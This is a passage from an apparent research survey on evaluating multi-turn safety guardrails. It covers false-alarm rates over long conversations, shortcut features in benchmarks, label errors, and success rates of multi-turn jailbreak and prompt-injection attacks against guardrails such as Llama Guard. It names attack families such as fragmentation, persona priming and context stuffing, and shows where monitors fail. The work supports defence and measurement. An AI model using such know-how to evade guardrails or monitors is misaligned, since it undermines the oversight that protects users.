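A guardrail with a seemingly excellent false positive rate of 1% per turn would interrupt almost one in five harmless 20-turn conversations. To keep the rate for whole conversations at 1%, the operator would need a rate per turn of 1 − 0.99^(1/20), or about 0.05%. Reaching that rate usually requires a higher threshold, which lowers recall.

Errors within a conversation are rarely independent, because the turns share a subject, a user and a style. A guardrail that rereads the whole history at every turn also processes mostly the same text each time. If it has a 1% false-alarm rate per turn, anywhere from 1% to 20% of 20-turn conversations could have at least one false alarm. The share would be 1% if the same conversations set off an alarm at every turn and the others never did, and 20% if no conversation had more than one.

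A less extreme case shows who bears the cost. Imagine that 5% of safe conversations are about sensitive subjects such as illness or abuse, and the guardrail wrongly flags 20% of their turns but none in other conversations. The average is still 1% per turn. Over 20 turns, the share of all safe conversations with a false alarm is

0.05 × (1 − 0.8²⁰) ≈ 0.049,

or about 5% instead of 18%. But nearly 99% of the sensitive conversations are interrupted. Clustered errors lower the total while concentrating it on a small group of users, who may need the assistant more than most.

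Repeated checks also help to catch harm. If a guardrail recognises 30% of unsafe turns and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one turn in about 83% of dialogues with five unsafe turns (1 − 0.7⁵). A flag on a later turn is less useful if the user already obtained the harmful information at the first unsafe turn. Errors are also unlikely to be independent if all five turns use the same trick, because a guardrail that misses one will probably miss the others.

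An operator can avoid part of this problem by choosing the threshold on whole conversations. Mishra and colleagues choose theirs on a mixture of safe and unsafe conversations that they keep out of the final test. A threshold chosen on single prompts doesn't carry over to conversations in the same way, even if the guardrail does well on those prompts.

### Dropping the assistant's replies

If the user's messages alone reveal most attacks, a guardrail doesn't need the full dialogue. Kim (2026) tested this in *Defensive M2S* (M2S means "multi-turn to single-turn") by discarding the replies and putting all the user's messages into a single list. The list uses hyphens, numbers, or a format resembling Python code.

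The motive is cost. If a user's message has U tokens and a reply has R, a guardrail that rereads the conversation after each of n turns processes

(U + R) × n(n + 1)/2

tokens in total. With 100 tokens per message and ten turns, that is 11,000 tokens, while the list of user messages has about 1,000. In Kim's main test, compression reduced the average input from over 3,000 tokens to fewer than 300, and to about 175 with hyphens or numbers.

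Kim trained three guardrails on 779 conversations, about half of them unsafe, with an average of 10.6 user messages. The main test was SafeDialBench, a collection of multi-turn attacks, from which Kim used 2,037 items. The table gives average recall over three training runs:

| Guardrail | Full conversations | Hyphens | Numbers | Python-like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 75.1% | 24.1% | 24.5% | 17.2% |
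| Nemotron Safety Guard | 99.0% | 67.6% | 87.8% | 82.9% |
| Qwen3Guard | 54.9% | 93.8% | 33.6% | 30.6% |

Kim highlights Qwen3Guard's 93.8% recall on hyphenated lists, which is almost 39 points better than its result on full conversations. This is weak evidence that the replies hurt detection, because changing the hyphens to numbers lowered recall by 60 points. The two kinds of list contain exactly the same messages at almost the same length, so neither the missing replies nor the shorter input can explain a gap that large. Qwen3Guard seems to have reacted to the format, or training may have worked much better in one case than in the other. The successful runs also used different random seeds from all the others.

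For the other two guardrails, full conversations worked better than every compressed version. Llama Guard lost about two thirds or more of its recall on the compressed versions. Results varied a lot between runs, though. Nemotron's recall with hyphens was 43%, 90% and 70% in its three runs, so some of the smaller differences in the table mean little.

All these figures have the same weakness, because Kim reports no false positive rate for SafeDialBench. A smaller test, with 102 attacks and 93 benign conversations, does report one. Llama Guard caught 98.0% of those attacks in all three compressed formats and wrongly flagged 1% to 2% of the benign conversations. Whether user messages are enough therefore depends on the attacks, since the same approach caught almost every attack in one collection and missed at least three quarters in another.

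This fits what Shen and colleagues found with an untrained GPT-5.2 monitor. When it was given only the user's requests, it missed fewer harmful conversations but raised twice as many false alarms. An attacker's messages often reveal the aim, and the assistant's polite, helpful replies may make the conversation look more normal.

A list of user messages cannot show whether the assistant complied with the request, so compression would make the safe and unsafe versions of the former colleague example identical. Kim acknowledges that discarding replies can hide the moment when an assistant begins to comply. Compression might still suit a guardrail that checks requests before the assistant answers, since its task is to judge what the user wants.

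### Giving Llama Guard the whole conversation

In all these tests, the guardrail receives a finished conversation. In *TRACE*, Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026) instead measured how often live attacks succeeded against an assistant, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with various defences. One defence was a version of Llama Guard 3 that they had adapted to multi-turn conversations. They used seven automated attack methods, each with 120 harmful aims.

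Without a defence, the attacks achieved 74.9% of the aims on average. With the adapted Llama Guard, they achieved 55.1%, so access to the conversation helped only moderately. The effect varied widely between attacks. For a method that escalates in small steps, Llama Guard reduced the success rate from 80.8% to 25.8%. For two methods that plan an attack and revise it as they go, the rate fell only from 90.8% to 89.2% and from 98.3% to 94.2%.

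Miah and colleagues also measured how much effort the attacker needed per success. They divided the average effort per aim, counted in turns or attempts depending on the method, by the success rate, and compared the result with that for the undefended assistant. With Llama Guard, the attack that escalates in small steps needed 4.8 times as much effort per success. The ratio for the two planning methods was 1.0, so Llama Guard hardly increased the effort they needed.

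Because these attackers can try repeatedly, a guardrail could stop most attempts and still let attackers achieve most of their aims. The 55.1% figure shows that Llama Guard is weak against persistent attackers, but Miah and colleagues report no single-prompt attacks on the same defence, so we can't tell how much of that weakness comes from the dialogue format.

The researchers do report both multi-turn and single-prompt results for their own method, TRACE, which trains the assistant itself to write an assessment before each reply instead of using a separate guardrail. The assistant lists signs of manipulation, rates how plausible a harmless and a harmful reading of the conversation are, and then decides whether to answer, answer cautiously or decline. Multi-turn attacks on this assistant succeeded 14.5% of the time on average. A strong single-prompt attack succeeded 11.7% of the time within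 three attempts and 38.3% within ten. The attacks are too different for a fair comparison, but these results don't suggest that a dialogue is always the harder case. The number of attempts seems to matter at least as much as whether the attack is a dialogue or a single prompt.

TRACE's assessments also suggest that attacks become easier to detect as they go on. In attacks, the assistant noted at least one sign of manipulation in 4% of first turns and 85% of seventh turns, while the share in benign conversations stayed near zero. Some of this rise is probably due to how the attacks work. Several stop once they succeed, so the conversations that reach a seventh turn include many in which earlier attempts failed and the attacker had to push harder. If such an attack succeeds at turn 3, it ends before the more obvious turns.

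An assistant protected by Llama Guard fully answered 90.3% of benign but sensitive prompts, compared with 93.0% without a defence. This drop seemed acceptable, but both benchmarks behind it consist of single prompts. A guardrail that reads whole conversations should also be tested on long, harmless ones, where false alarms can add up.

### A test that would separate the effects

None of these studies presents the same case as a prompt, as one turn and as several turns. A builder could do this by rewriting a real or generated dialogue into shorter versions. For the former colleague, the single request might be: "She left before we could give her a farewell card, and she has stopped answering my messages. A workmate thinks she has moved to one of these two streets. Which should I put on the envelope?"

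| Version | What the guardrail receives |
|---|---|
| Prompt | One request with everything the user says in the dialogue |
| One turn | The same request and the final reply |
| Padded turn | The one-turn version with harmless text added, to match the length of the dialogue |
| Plain dialogue | The user's separate messages, neutral words in place of the earlier replies, padding to keep the length equal, and the same final reply |
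| Full dialogue | The user's separate messages, all the original replies |

Comparing the prompt with the one-turn version shows what the final reply adds. The padded turn shows the effect of length, and the plain dialogue shows the effect of scattering the evidence. The full dialogue shows whether the assistant's earlier replies help or mislead. Running the guardrail after every turn of the full dialogue, as well as once at the end, would measure the drawbacks of repeated checks.

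Safe items need to be chosen carefully because a prompt's label depends on the request, while a conversation's label may depend on the reply. The comparison between a prompt and a one-turn conversation should therefore use only harmful requests that the assistant fulfils and benign twins that it answers helpfully, so that the prompt and the conversation have the same label. The other comparisons can also include pairs with identical requests and different final replies. Annotators should label each version separately, since rewriting four messages as one can change what they imply.

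The researchers would also have to hold the false positive rate constant. They could set the threshold for each version so that the guardrail wrongly flags 5% of the safe cases, and then compare recall. With the default threshold, a version could appear easier only because it made the guardrail flag more cases, both safe and unsafe, as happened to Aegis Defensive. For the version with repeated checks, the 5% should apply to whole conversations. Guardrails that return only a verdict have no threshold to adjust, so the researchers would have to report both recall and the false positive rate for them.

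Using the same cases throughout makes the test fairly cheap. Suppose a guardrail catches 10% of the unsafe cases only in the padded turn and 5% only in the plain dialogue, with the same verdict on the rest. Recall is then five points lower for the dialogue. With 1,000 unsafe cases, the standard error of that difference is

√((0.10 + 0.05 − 0.05²) / 1,000) ≈ 0.012,

or 1.2 points, which is small enough to detect the effect. With 200 cases it would be 2.7 points, and the result would be doubtful.

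Pham and colleagues' method of presenting one case in several formats would provide much of the material for the test. The test should include guardrails that can take a conversation history, since most of those that Zhang and colleagues examined were not designed for it. If recall dropped as soon as the researchers added padding, shortening the input would be a sensible remedy, even if it meant leaving out some replies. If recall dropped only when they split the request into separate messages, the guardrail would need training on dialogues whose label depends on reading the turns together.

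## Can a guardrail score well by reading surface features?

A guardrail can score well without judging safety if some other feature of the test conversations, called a shortcut, predicts the label. The clearest example comes from CoSafe, a public collection of 1,800 conversations that Mishra and colleagues used in their study of risk accumulation. All 750 unsafe conversations have three user turns and the other 1,050 have one, so counting turns gives an AUROC of 1.0. GPT-4o-mini, which received the full text, reached only 0.66.

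GPT-4o-mini may have judged safety correctly even where its answers didn't match the labels. The one-turn group is labeled "negative" because its harm doesn't build up over several turns, but many of those conversations are direct attacks. A judge model that rates both groups as harmful would therefore do badly on this test.

Mishra and colleagues' simplest detector, a weighted sum of three signals, had an AUROC of 0.9999 on CoSafe. To remove the effect of length, they replaced the one-turn group with 132 harmless ShareGPT conversations of three user turns each. The AUROC fell to 0.083, meaning the harmless conversations nearly always got the higher risk score. One of the three signals measures how far a conversation has moved from its opening subject, and ordinary users apparently moved further from theirs than these attackers did.

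Testing on a randomly held-out part of the data would not have exposed the problem. *When Benchmarks Mislead* (2026), a study of fake news and sarcasm detection, explains that a shortcut is equally present in both parts of a random split, so a classifier that learns it in training does just as well in testing.

### CRA-Bench and what it left in

Mishra and colleagues responded by building CRA-Bench, a set of 1,200 generated conversations with eight user turns each. Half are unsafe, and the other half are benign counterparts on the same topics. The unsafe conversations belong to three threat families: fragmentation, behavioral conditioning and aggregation (gathering harmless facts about a person). Counting turns now gives an AUROC of about 0.5, which is chance level, but the unsafe and benign conversations may still differ in word count.

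A program generated these conversations by filling in 75 templates, and one user message appeared 200 times. CRA-Net, a small neural network that Mishra and colleagues trained on part of the data, reached an AUROC of 0.993 on the rest. They suspected the network had partly learned the templates, so they had GPT-4o-mini write eight paraphrases of each template and generated the conversations again. The number of distinct user messages rose from 1,197 to 3,359, and the most common one appeared 36 times.

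After retraining on the paraphrased version, CRA-Net scored 0.829. On fragmentation alone it fell from 0.959 to 0.417, which is worse than chance. Mishra and colleagues treat the drop as a measure of how much memorised templates had raised the first score. Memorisation probably explains part of the drop, but varied wording did not lower the score of every version. A variant of CRA-Net without one of the training penalties improved from 0.881 to 0.931.

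They then added two more threat families, for a total of 2,000 conversations. In persona priming, the user sets up a character for the assistant to play and later asks for harmful content in that role. In context stuffing, the user surrounds a harmful request with long harmless ones.

Even the largest version fills about 32,000 messages from only 139 templates, or 1,251 wordings counting paraphrases. Paraphrasing changes a template's words but not its plot, so a guardrail trained on this data could still learn to recognise a few dozen plots.

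Names are another clue to the label in the aggregation family, because the benign twins ask about historical figures such as Marie Curie and Alan Turing, while the unsafe conversations are about invented people. The name-detection software recognises more names in the benign twins, so the signal for accumulated personal information tends to be higher for them than for the unsafe conversations. On the first version of CRA-Bench, the weighted sum had an AUROC of 0.159 for this family, and the topic signal alone had an AUROC of zero. An AUROC of zero means that the topic signal separates the two classes perfectly once its scores are reversed.

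GPT-4o-mini, Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard reached an AUROC of about 1.0 on the eight-turn transcripts from CRA-Bench when given the full text. None of them had trained on CRA-Bench, so they can't have memorised its templates. Either the harm is obvious in the full text, or the conversations contain general clues that these models already associate with harm. In both cases, scores this high leave almost no room to tell a good guardrail from a very good one.

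### Leaving out a whole threat family

A stricter check is to train a detector on all but one of the threat families and test it on the missing one. Mishra and colleagues did this with CRA-Net on the paraphrased data. The table compares the AUROC with that of a version trained on every family:

| Threat family | Trained on all five | This family left out |
|---|---|---|
| Fragmentation | 0.905 | 0.339 |
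| Behavioral conditioning | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| Aggregation | 0.971 | 0.418 |
| Persona priming | 0.864 | 0.745 |
| Context stuffing | 0.974 | 0.636 |

The average falls from 0.94 to 0.63, and for two families CRA-Net ranks unsafe conversations below safe ones more often than not. Only the score for behavioral conditioning does not fall. Mishra and colleagues attribute this to refusals declining over the conversation, whichever template is used. CRA-Net measures that decline with a list of refusal phrases, so even its one clear success depends on surface wording.

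More varied training data helped. With three families in the data, which left two for training, the average was 0.384. With five, it rose to 0.628, which slightly overstates the improvement because this average includes two families that the first does not. On the three families common to both, the average rose to 0.586. Mishra and colleagues also tried penalising the network whenever its internal state revealed which family a conversation came from, but this raised the five-family average only from 0.628 to 0.647.

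These results are stronger evidence about CRA-Net than about guardrails in general. CRA-Net receives none of the text, only eight numbers per turn, such as the length of the reply and the count of newly mentioned names. Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard scored at least 0.97 on every family without any training on CRA-Bench. The results also show that CRA-Net's high scores on familiar families came largely from patterns specific to each family, which an ordinary test split had not revealed.

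### Other clues and how to control them

Turn counts and templates are only two of the clues that generated dialogues can contain. Most have a fairly direct remedy:

| Possible clue | How it gets into the data | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Attacks take more turns, or harmful answers run longer than refusals | Match both turns and words |
| Generator style | Different models or instructions produce the two classes | One generator with the same instructions for both classes |
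| Refusal wording | Safe replies come from models that decline | Safe replies that engage, and some unsafe conversations that include a refusal |
| Sensitive vocabulary | Only unsafe conversations mention dangerous subjects | Benign twins and hard benign items |
| Position of the harmful turn | The builder stops at the first unsafe reply, or a template always puts the harm last | Vary the onset turn and continue some conversations beyond it |
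| Familiar scenarios | Versions of one scenario appear in both training and test data | Splits by scenario family |

MTAG-Bench, the dataset by Subramanian and colleagues, combines several of these controls: twins, equal numbers of user turns within each pair, splits by scenario family and a separate hard benign set.

Generator style is easy to overlook because many builders take their unsafe and benign conversations from different sources. For one of their test sets, Zhang and colleagues used human-written attacks that came without replies, and a single model generated the replies. The benign conversations came from WildChat with ChatGPT's original replies. A guardrail could partly separate the classes by detecting which model wrote the replies. Miah and colleagues trained their assistant on a similar mixture, with automated attacks on three models for the unsafe class and four existing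 collections for the benign one. They added harmless conversations on sensitive subjects, which makes vocabulary less useful for telling the classes apart but introduces another source.

Even when one model writes all the conversations, surface features can reveal the class if the model's instructions differ between classes. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, examined logs of AI agents, some of which had followed instructions that an attacker planted in the material they processed. The same Llama model wrote all 12,536 logs in one benchmark, AgentDrift, but used a separate template for each category. A classifier based only on word frequencies reached an AUROC of 0.999. The string "2026", for example, appeared in 74% of the benign training logs and under 5% of the attacked ones. Removing digits and names barely changed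 the score, because many other words also distinguished the classes.

Abbasi and colleagues then left whole subject areas, such as banking or medicine, out of training. The word classifier still scored at least 0.98 on each, because the same templates appeared in all of them. It scored 0.52 on AgentDojo, a benchmark from another source, and only this test exposed the shortcut. Splitting data by subject or scenario catches some shortcuts but misses any that the generator repeats everywhere.

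A classifier that uses only the length of the reply can rival much more elaborate methods. *Latent Safety Probes* (2026) compares one with probes, which are small classifiers that use a model's internal activations. On one of its tasks, the length classifier did better for three of four model families. For the fourth, Mistral, the probe's AUROC was only 2.5 points higher.

Vocabulary causes trouble mainly through false alarms. *GLiGuard* attributes some of its guardrail's errors to harmless, figurative uses of phrases such as "burn it down". *PIDS-Bench* (2026) tests detectors of prompt injection, the attempt to override an assistant's instructions. Its word-frequency classifier learned to associate words like "disregard" and "guidelines" with attacks. Such words occur in 22.7% of 872 hard benign prompts from outside sources. The classifier assigned a 0.85 probability of attack to a user's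 request for help writing instructions that would make a legal research tool resist prompt injection.

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a systematic way to build twins that counter this error. For each harmful category, the builders list the words it shares with legitimate uses, and then those uses. For arson, the shared words include "accelerant", and the legitimate uses include fire investigation. The generator uses the same vocabulary for both the harmful and benign examples.

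Alarm words don't explain everything guardrails do, though. Subramanian and colleagues took 926 conversations that Llama Guard had flagged in another dataset and deleted 15% of the user's words from each. Deleting words according to a list of risky terms changed 7.2% of the verdicts to safe. Random deletion changed 17.7%, and deleting words their own model had identified as evidence changed 50.6%. The comparison with random deletion puts the list method at a slight disadvantage, because once a conversation has no listed words left, the procedure deletes others in order from the beginning. Still, most of Llama Guard's verdicts evidently did not depend on the most obvious words.

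*LongGuard* (2026) has a useful design for testing the effect of position. It hides a short passage with a known label in neutral text and varies the total length and the passage's position separately. In a further control, it repeats an unsafe passage until it fills the whole length, so the text is long but the harmful share doesn't shrink. A dialogue builder could similarly vary the turn where the unsafe content begins while keeping the number of turns fixed.

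### A practical audit

It is hard to think of every clue in advance. A builder can instead train a few simple classifiers that receive too little information to judge safety properly, and find out how well they do:

| What the classifier receives | What a high score suggests |
|---|---|
| Length alone (turns, and words per message) | The classes differ in length |
| Words alone (frequencies, without order) | Vocabulary or generator style predicts the label |
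| Requests alone | The user's side reveals the label, so the test says little about judging replies |
| Last reply alone | The earlier turns are unnecessary, so the test says little about judging dialogues |

*Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) includes a word-frequency classifier as a transparent lower bound on how much wording alone reveals. A high score in the last two rows is not always a flaw, because if the benign twins pursue a safe aim, their requests ought to differ from those in the unsafe conversations. But a high score from the last reply alone is a concern if the builder presents the test as a measure of reasoning across turns.

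When the classifiers are tested, all versions of one scenario, including twins and paraphrases, should stay on the same side of any split. The builder should then repeat the test with a whole threat family left out of training and, if possible, with conversations from another generator. If a words-only classifier scores 0.95 on familiar families but 0.55 on new ones, it relies on something specific to the templates. If it still scores 0.95, as in AgentDrift, it may be relying on either a real difference or a clue common to the entire dataset.

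On the two versions of the four-turn former colleague conversation, the requests-only classifier can't beat chance, but the last-reply classifier might. If the generated safe replies tended to mention the old employer and the unsafe ones a street, the last-reply classifier could use those words to tell the two versions apart in most pairs. The builder could then add safe conversations in which the assistant mentions a street for a legitimate reason, such as giving the address of a card shop.

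The next step is to compare the guardrail with these classifiers, and average scores are not enough for that. Suppose a rule that flags long conversations catches 90 of 100 unsafe ones and misses the ten short ones. A guardrail also catches 90, of which 88 are long and two are short. Its recall is 90% overall but only 20% on the short conversations. If it had caught 81 long ones and nine short ones, its overall recall would be the same, but length would not explain it.

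*Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) compares a monitor based on Claude Opus 4.6 with a simple surface feature, average command length, on LinuxArena, a collection of logs from agents working on computer systems. Attacks in LinuxArena tend to use shorter commands, and average command length alone gives an AUROC of 0.91. Among logs with commands of similar length, length scored only 0.61 while the monitor still scored 0.90, so the monitor was not relying on length alone.

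The audit consists of three questions of increasing strength. Does the clue predict the label? Are the guardrail's decisions associated with the clue? Does changing only the clue change the decisions? A yes to one question is a reason to ask the next, but only a yes to the third comes close to showing that the guardrail relies on the clue.

Demirkiran and Ernstberger tested whether guardrails react to a marker that a dataset based on AgentDojo puts around text supplied by an attacker. Claude Haiku 4.5, acting as a guardrail, blocked 74% of the safe steps whose history included the marker and 0.4% of those without it. When the researchers reworded the marker in 32 safe steps and changed nothing else, blocking fell by 17 percentage points, compared with 3 points for a placebo edit that altered only the spacing. Haiku was therefore sensitive to the wording, but the effect was far smaller than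 the original gap. The same rewording had no overall effect on GPT-5.6 Luna.

A dialogue builder could edit reply length or refusal phrases in the same way. Each edited conversation needs a placebo version and several runs, because hosted models sometimes give different verdicts on identical text. Someone also has to check that the edit did not change the correct label. Demirkiran and Ernstberger did not have people do this check independently, and their new marker made it more explicit that the text came from an untrusted source.

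This part of the audit matters most for guardrails trained on data from the same builder. A simple classifier learns the test's peculiarities because the audit trains it on them. A guardrail that wasn't trained on similar data can benefit from a shortcut only if it already associates that surface feature with the same label, as it may with refusal wording.

### When a surface clue is real evidence

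A test builder can match the unsafe and benign classes too closely. In actual use, people who ask about accelerants may be more likely than average to be planning arson, even if most are not. Users who rephrase a refused request several times produce longer conversations, and a plain refusal usually means that the reply is safe. A guardrail gains nothing from using these features on a test that makes them equally common in both classes. Demirkiran and Ernstberger accept this point, noting that the marker in their data shows where the text came from, which is relevant to whether the agent should act on it.

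How much such a clue is worth depends on the base rate. Imagine a word that occurs in 40% of unsafe conversations and 1% of safe ones, and suppose that one conversation in a thousand is unsafe. The share of conversations containing the word that are unsafe is

(0.001 × 0.40) / (0.001 × 0.40 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.04.

The word raises the probability of harm about 40-fold, so a guardrail should use it as evidence. But if a guardrail flagged conversations on the word alone, 96% of its flags would be wrong. In a matched test, where the word is equally common in unsafe and benign conversations, it would not help tell them apart. That test shows whether the guardrail can judge the remaining evidence, but not how many alarms it would raise in a real product.

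Security is another reason to favour matched tests, because an attacker can usually change a conversation's length and vocabulary more easily than its purpose. A surface feature that identifies today's attacks may stop working once attackers learn about it, so a guardrail needs to detect attacks without relying on it.

Benign conversations that are too simple can inflate a detector's score. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (Sheta, Deuja and colleagues, 2026) tested a detector that uses a model's gradients (the changes to its parameters that a request would produce in training) on 537 attacks written by people. The detector's AUROC was 0.98 when the benign class was 183 generated chats, mostly two turns long and about subjects like cooking and travel. It was 0.76 when the benign class was 2,000 real conversations from WildChat, with a spread of lengths similar to the attacks.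 A threshold that wrongly flagged 9% of the generated chats flagged 91% of the real ones. Not all of those flags were mistakes, because the researchers had left some attempted attacks among the real conversations, but the generated chats had clearly made the detector look far better than it was.

The two kinds of benign material therefore suit different measurements. Close twins test whether a guardrail can tell harmful conversations from harmless ones on the same subject. An unmatched sample from the intended product, with its natural mix of lengths and topics, can be used to measure the false positive rate and choose a sensible threshold. Averaging the two results would hide the failure of a guardrail that separates harmful conversations from ordinary chats only by blocking every conversation about fire.

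## Are the safe and unsafe labels right?

When a guardrail passes a conversation labelled unsafe, the test counts a miss, even if the label is wrong. Test builders can choose the label first and have a generator write a reply to match, have a judge model label the finished conversation, or pay people to label it. All three methods produce some wrong labels, and some published scores depend heavily on how many.

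### When the label comes first

A label fixed in advance records what the builder asked for, which may not be what the generator wrote. A model told to write an unsafe reply might write a vague one, or include sensible advice. Kang and colleagues seem to have expected this when generating their data on general regulation. They instruct the generator to avoid replies that are harmless but beside the point, and replies that tell the user to check for permission first. These instructions probably help, but someone has to read the replies to find out how much.

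Safe labels can be wrong too. One version of the instruction for turning unsafe items into safe ones lists satire as an acceptable purpose, along with awareness, defence and education. But a hateful post rewritten as satire might still break a platform's rules. In that case, a guardrail would be right to flag it, but the test would count the flag as a false alarm.

The labels in *Poly-Guard*'s finance and law sets are the most doubtful, because they depend on the request. The unsafe conversations there pair a disguised malicious request with any o4-mini answer that isn't a refusal. Suppose a request for help hiding a conflict of interest from clients is reworded to ask for a letter that keeps things simple and reassuring. If o4-mini wrote a friendly letter that plainly disclosed the conflict, the conversation would still be labelled unsafe.

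The rewording can also lose the harmful aim altogether. Kang and colleagues told the model that an answer to the new version must still fully address the original request, but they don't describe checking whether it did, or whether the replies were harmful. They also don't mention people checking the labels when they explain how they built the dataset. This makes the finance scores hard to interpret. WildGuard's recall of about 50% on the largest finance set could mean that it missed half of the harmful replies or that only half of the replies were harmful.

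### When a judge model decides

A judge model labels what the assistant wrote, so it can detect when a generator didn't follow its instructions. But judges differ in what they label unsafe. When Subramanian and colleagues reran their 182 unsafe test conversations, their original judges labeled 99 of the final replies unsafe, but Gemma 4, a Google model that wasn't used to build the dataset, labeled only 51 unsafe.

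Guardrails disagree even more when they act as judges. Subramanian and colleagues ran two of them on 8,057 conversations from the positive class of another attack dataset. Llama Guard flagged 926 and Google's ShieldGemma flagged 1,029, but only 255 conversations were flagged by both. A test built only from the conversations Llama Guard flagged would therefore be very different from one built only from those ShieldGemma flagged.

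Builders can choose a judge by comparing each candidate's labels with human labels. Liao and colleagues had human annotators label 390 of their companion conversations and measured each model's agreement with them using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement). Claude Sonnet 5 reached 0.95, Gemini 3.8 Flash 0.84 and GPT-4o 0.78.

These averages depend mostly on the weakest companion, GPT-4o mini, which the annotators found unsafe in 44% of its conversations. When Gemini 3.8 Flash played the companion, they found only about six unsafe conversations out of 129. For these conversations, kappa was 0.79 with Claude Sonnet 5 as the judge and 0.11 with GPT-4o. With so few unsafe cases, one or two verdicts can change kappa a lot. Still, a judge that does well on an unsafe assistant may not do well on a safer one.

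### Replaying a conversation without the suspect request

Subramanian and colleagues wanted stronger evidence than a judge's verdict on a single transcript. They got it from the counterfactual replays introduced earlier, which swap a suspicious request for a neutral one and let the target model answer again. To choose what to replace, they find the first reply that the judge confidently scores as unsafe, then pick out user messages near it and earlier ones that may have contributed. They test single passages as well as whole messages, using neutral phrases such as "the general topic being discussed". After each replay, they calculate the fall in the unsafe score,

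Δ = original score − score after the replacement.

A fall in the score of 0.40 or more counts as strong evidence, and a fall of at least 0.25 but less than 0.40 counts as weak evidence. If the score changes by less than 0.15 in either direction, the text can serve as a negative control, an example of wording that made no difference.

Suppose the judge gives the unsafe ending a score of 0.80 in the four-turn version of the former colleague example. Replacing the message that names the two streets leaves the assistant with nothing to choose between, and the score might drop to 0.10. Δ would then be 0.70, which is strong evidence. Replacing the opening message, which asks for help with a card, might only lower the score to 0.78, and that message would then be a negative control.

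This method can miss the judge's mistakes, because the same judge scores both versions. If a judge rated any discussion of drugs as unsafe, even a pharmacist's advice, replacing the question about drugs would change the subject and lower the score. The replay would then seem to confirm a wrong label. The replay shows that the request caused the unsafe rating, but people still have to decide whether that rating was correct.

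### What two annotators found

Two annotators therefore read all 182 unsafe test conversations independently and in different orders. They did not know the dataset's labels, the judge's scores or the replay results. In the table, an annotator confirmed a label if they judged the outcome unsafe or partially unsafe.

| Support for the unsafe label | Conversations | Both confirm | One confirms | Neither confirms |
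|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong counterfactual evidence | 95 | 80 (84.2%) | 7 | 8 |
| Weak counterfactual evidence | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Language model only | 86 | 36 (41.9%) | 10 | 40 |
| All | 182 | 117 (64.3%) | 17 | 48 |

A gap this large is very unlikely to be due to chance. The 95% confidence intervals are 76% to 90% for labels with strong counterfactual evidence and 32% to 52% for labels that only a language model had confirmed.

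The replays probably select clear cases as well as checking labels. A score can fall by 0.40 only if it was at least that high before, and a failure that disappears when one passage is replaced is likely to be obvious. A smaller comparison within the 86 language-model labels shows a similar pattern. In 21 of these conversations, replacing a whole message had lowered the score enough to count as evidence, but replacing a single passage had not. Both annotators confirmed 12 of these 21 labels (57%), compared with 24 of the other 65 (37%).

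Borderline cases don't explain most of the unconfirmed labels. The annotators agreed on 90.7% of the conversations, with a kappa of 0.78, and disagreed on only 17. In 48, neither annotator found the outcome even partially unsafe, though this count includes any conversations they marked as unclear. The simplest explanation is that the judge models were often wrong, although both annotators could have made the same mistakes.

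Subramanian and colleagues had people check only the unsafe labels, so the study doesn't show how many of the 182 benign test conversations contain something harmful.

### How much a human check can show

Other datasets have done much better in human checks. In *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026), a doctoral student and an undergraduate in computer science each reviewed 128 items from a guardrail dataset. One agreed with every label, and the other disagreed with one.

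The annotators in the two studies had different tasks. Those in *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* also checked whether each label matched its written explanation, so they apparently could see the label, and people tend to accept an answer that looks reasonable. Subramanian and colleagues' annotators had to judge long conversations for themselves. The sample of 128 is also small. Even if a reviewer finds no errors in 128 random items, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 2.3%.

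Two datasets that combine images and text fall in between. Human reviewers of *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026) judged 94.3% of 4,500 images, requests and responses correct. For *ShieldCLIP* (2026), three annotators voted on each of 1,000 generated image-text pairs, and the automatic labels matched the majority vote on 86% of captions and 81% of images. These figures are only a rough guide to error rates in dialogues, but they suggest that builders should measure the rate instead of assuming it is negligible.

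People also make mistakes when they get tired, miss a detail from six turns earlier, or don't know enough to tell whether a technical answer would work. Reading long dialogues is slow, so human checks usually cover only a sample. It makes sense to focus those checks where the labels are weakest, such as on *Poly-Guard*'s disguised requests or the conversations that failed to produce counterfactual evidence.

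### Why a dialogue also needs an onset turn

A single label for a whole conversation doesn't show when a guardrail should have flagged it. Suppose a dialogue has eight turns and the first unsafe reply comes at turn 6. If the guardrail flagged turn 2, the test would count that as a success, although nothing unsafe had been said yet. If a developer makes training data by cutting the dialogue after each turn and marking all eight pieces unsafe, five of them have the wrong label, and the guardrail learns to treat harmless openings as violations.

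Liao and colleagues avoided this when they built the training data for CompanionGuard. Their judge had to quote the replies that made a conversation unsafe and give their turn numbers. The lowest number is the onset turn, t*. Each unsafe conversation then yields two examples:

- **Safe:** the conversation up to and including turn t* − 1.
- **Unsafe:** the same conversation extended through turn t*.

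In the former colleague example, the safe version would end after turn 3, when the assistant has rewritten the card without commenting on the streets. The unsafe version would add turn 4, in which the assistant picks a street. Both have the same topic, characters and style, so a guardrail can tell them apart only by the last turn. It also learns that a conversation can be moving toward an unsafe response and still be safe.

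Cutting the training conversations at the onset seems to have reduced false alarms. Liao and colleagues compared CompanionGuard with a version trained on the same number of examples from full conversations. CompanionGuard had a false positive rate of 27.1%, compared with 45.9% for the other version, and a similar F1. They had cut the test conversations in the same way, which gives CompanionGuard some advantage, but a guardrail that runs after every reply has to make this kind of decision too.

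However, the construction drops everything after the first unsafe reply, including any later replies in which the assistant corrects itself. If CompanionGuard misses that first unsafe reply, it has to judge later ones with it in the history, a situation absent from its training data. The construction also leaves out about 40,000 conversations that stayed safe to the end, so every safe example comes from a conversation that was about to turn unsafe. When the opening reply was unsafe, there was no earlier turn to use as the safe example. The totals of 10,561 unsafe and 7,142 safe examples imply that this happened 3,419 times.

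Each unsafe example adds both a user request and the assistant's reply, so a guardrail could learn to react to the user's last message, such as the question about the envelope, instead of the assistant's answer. Adding a version in which the assistant answers the same question safely would prevent this.

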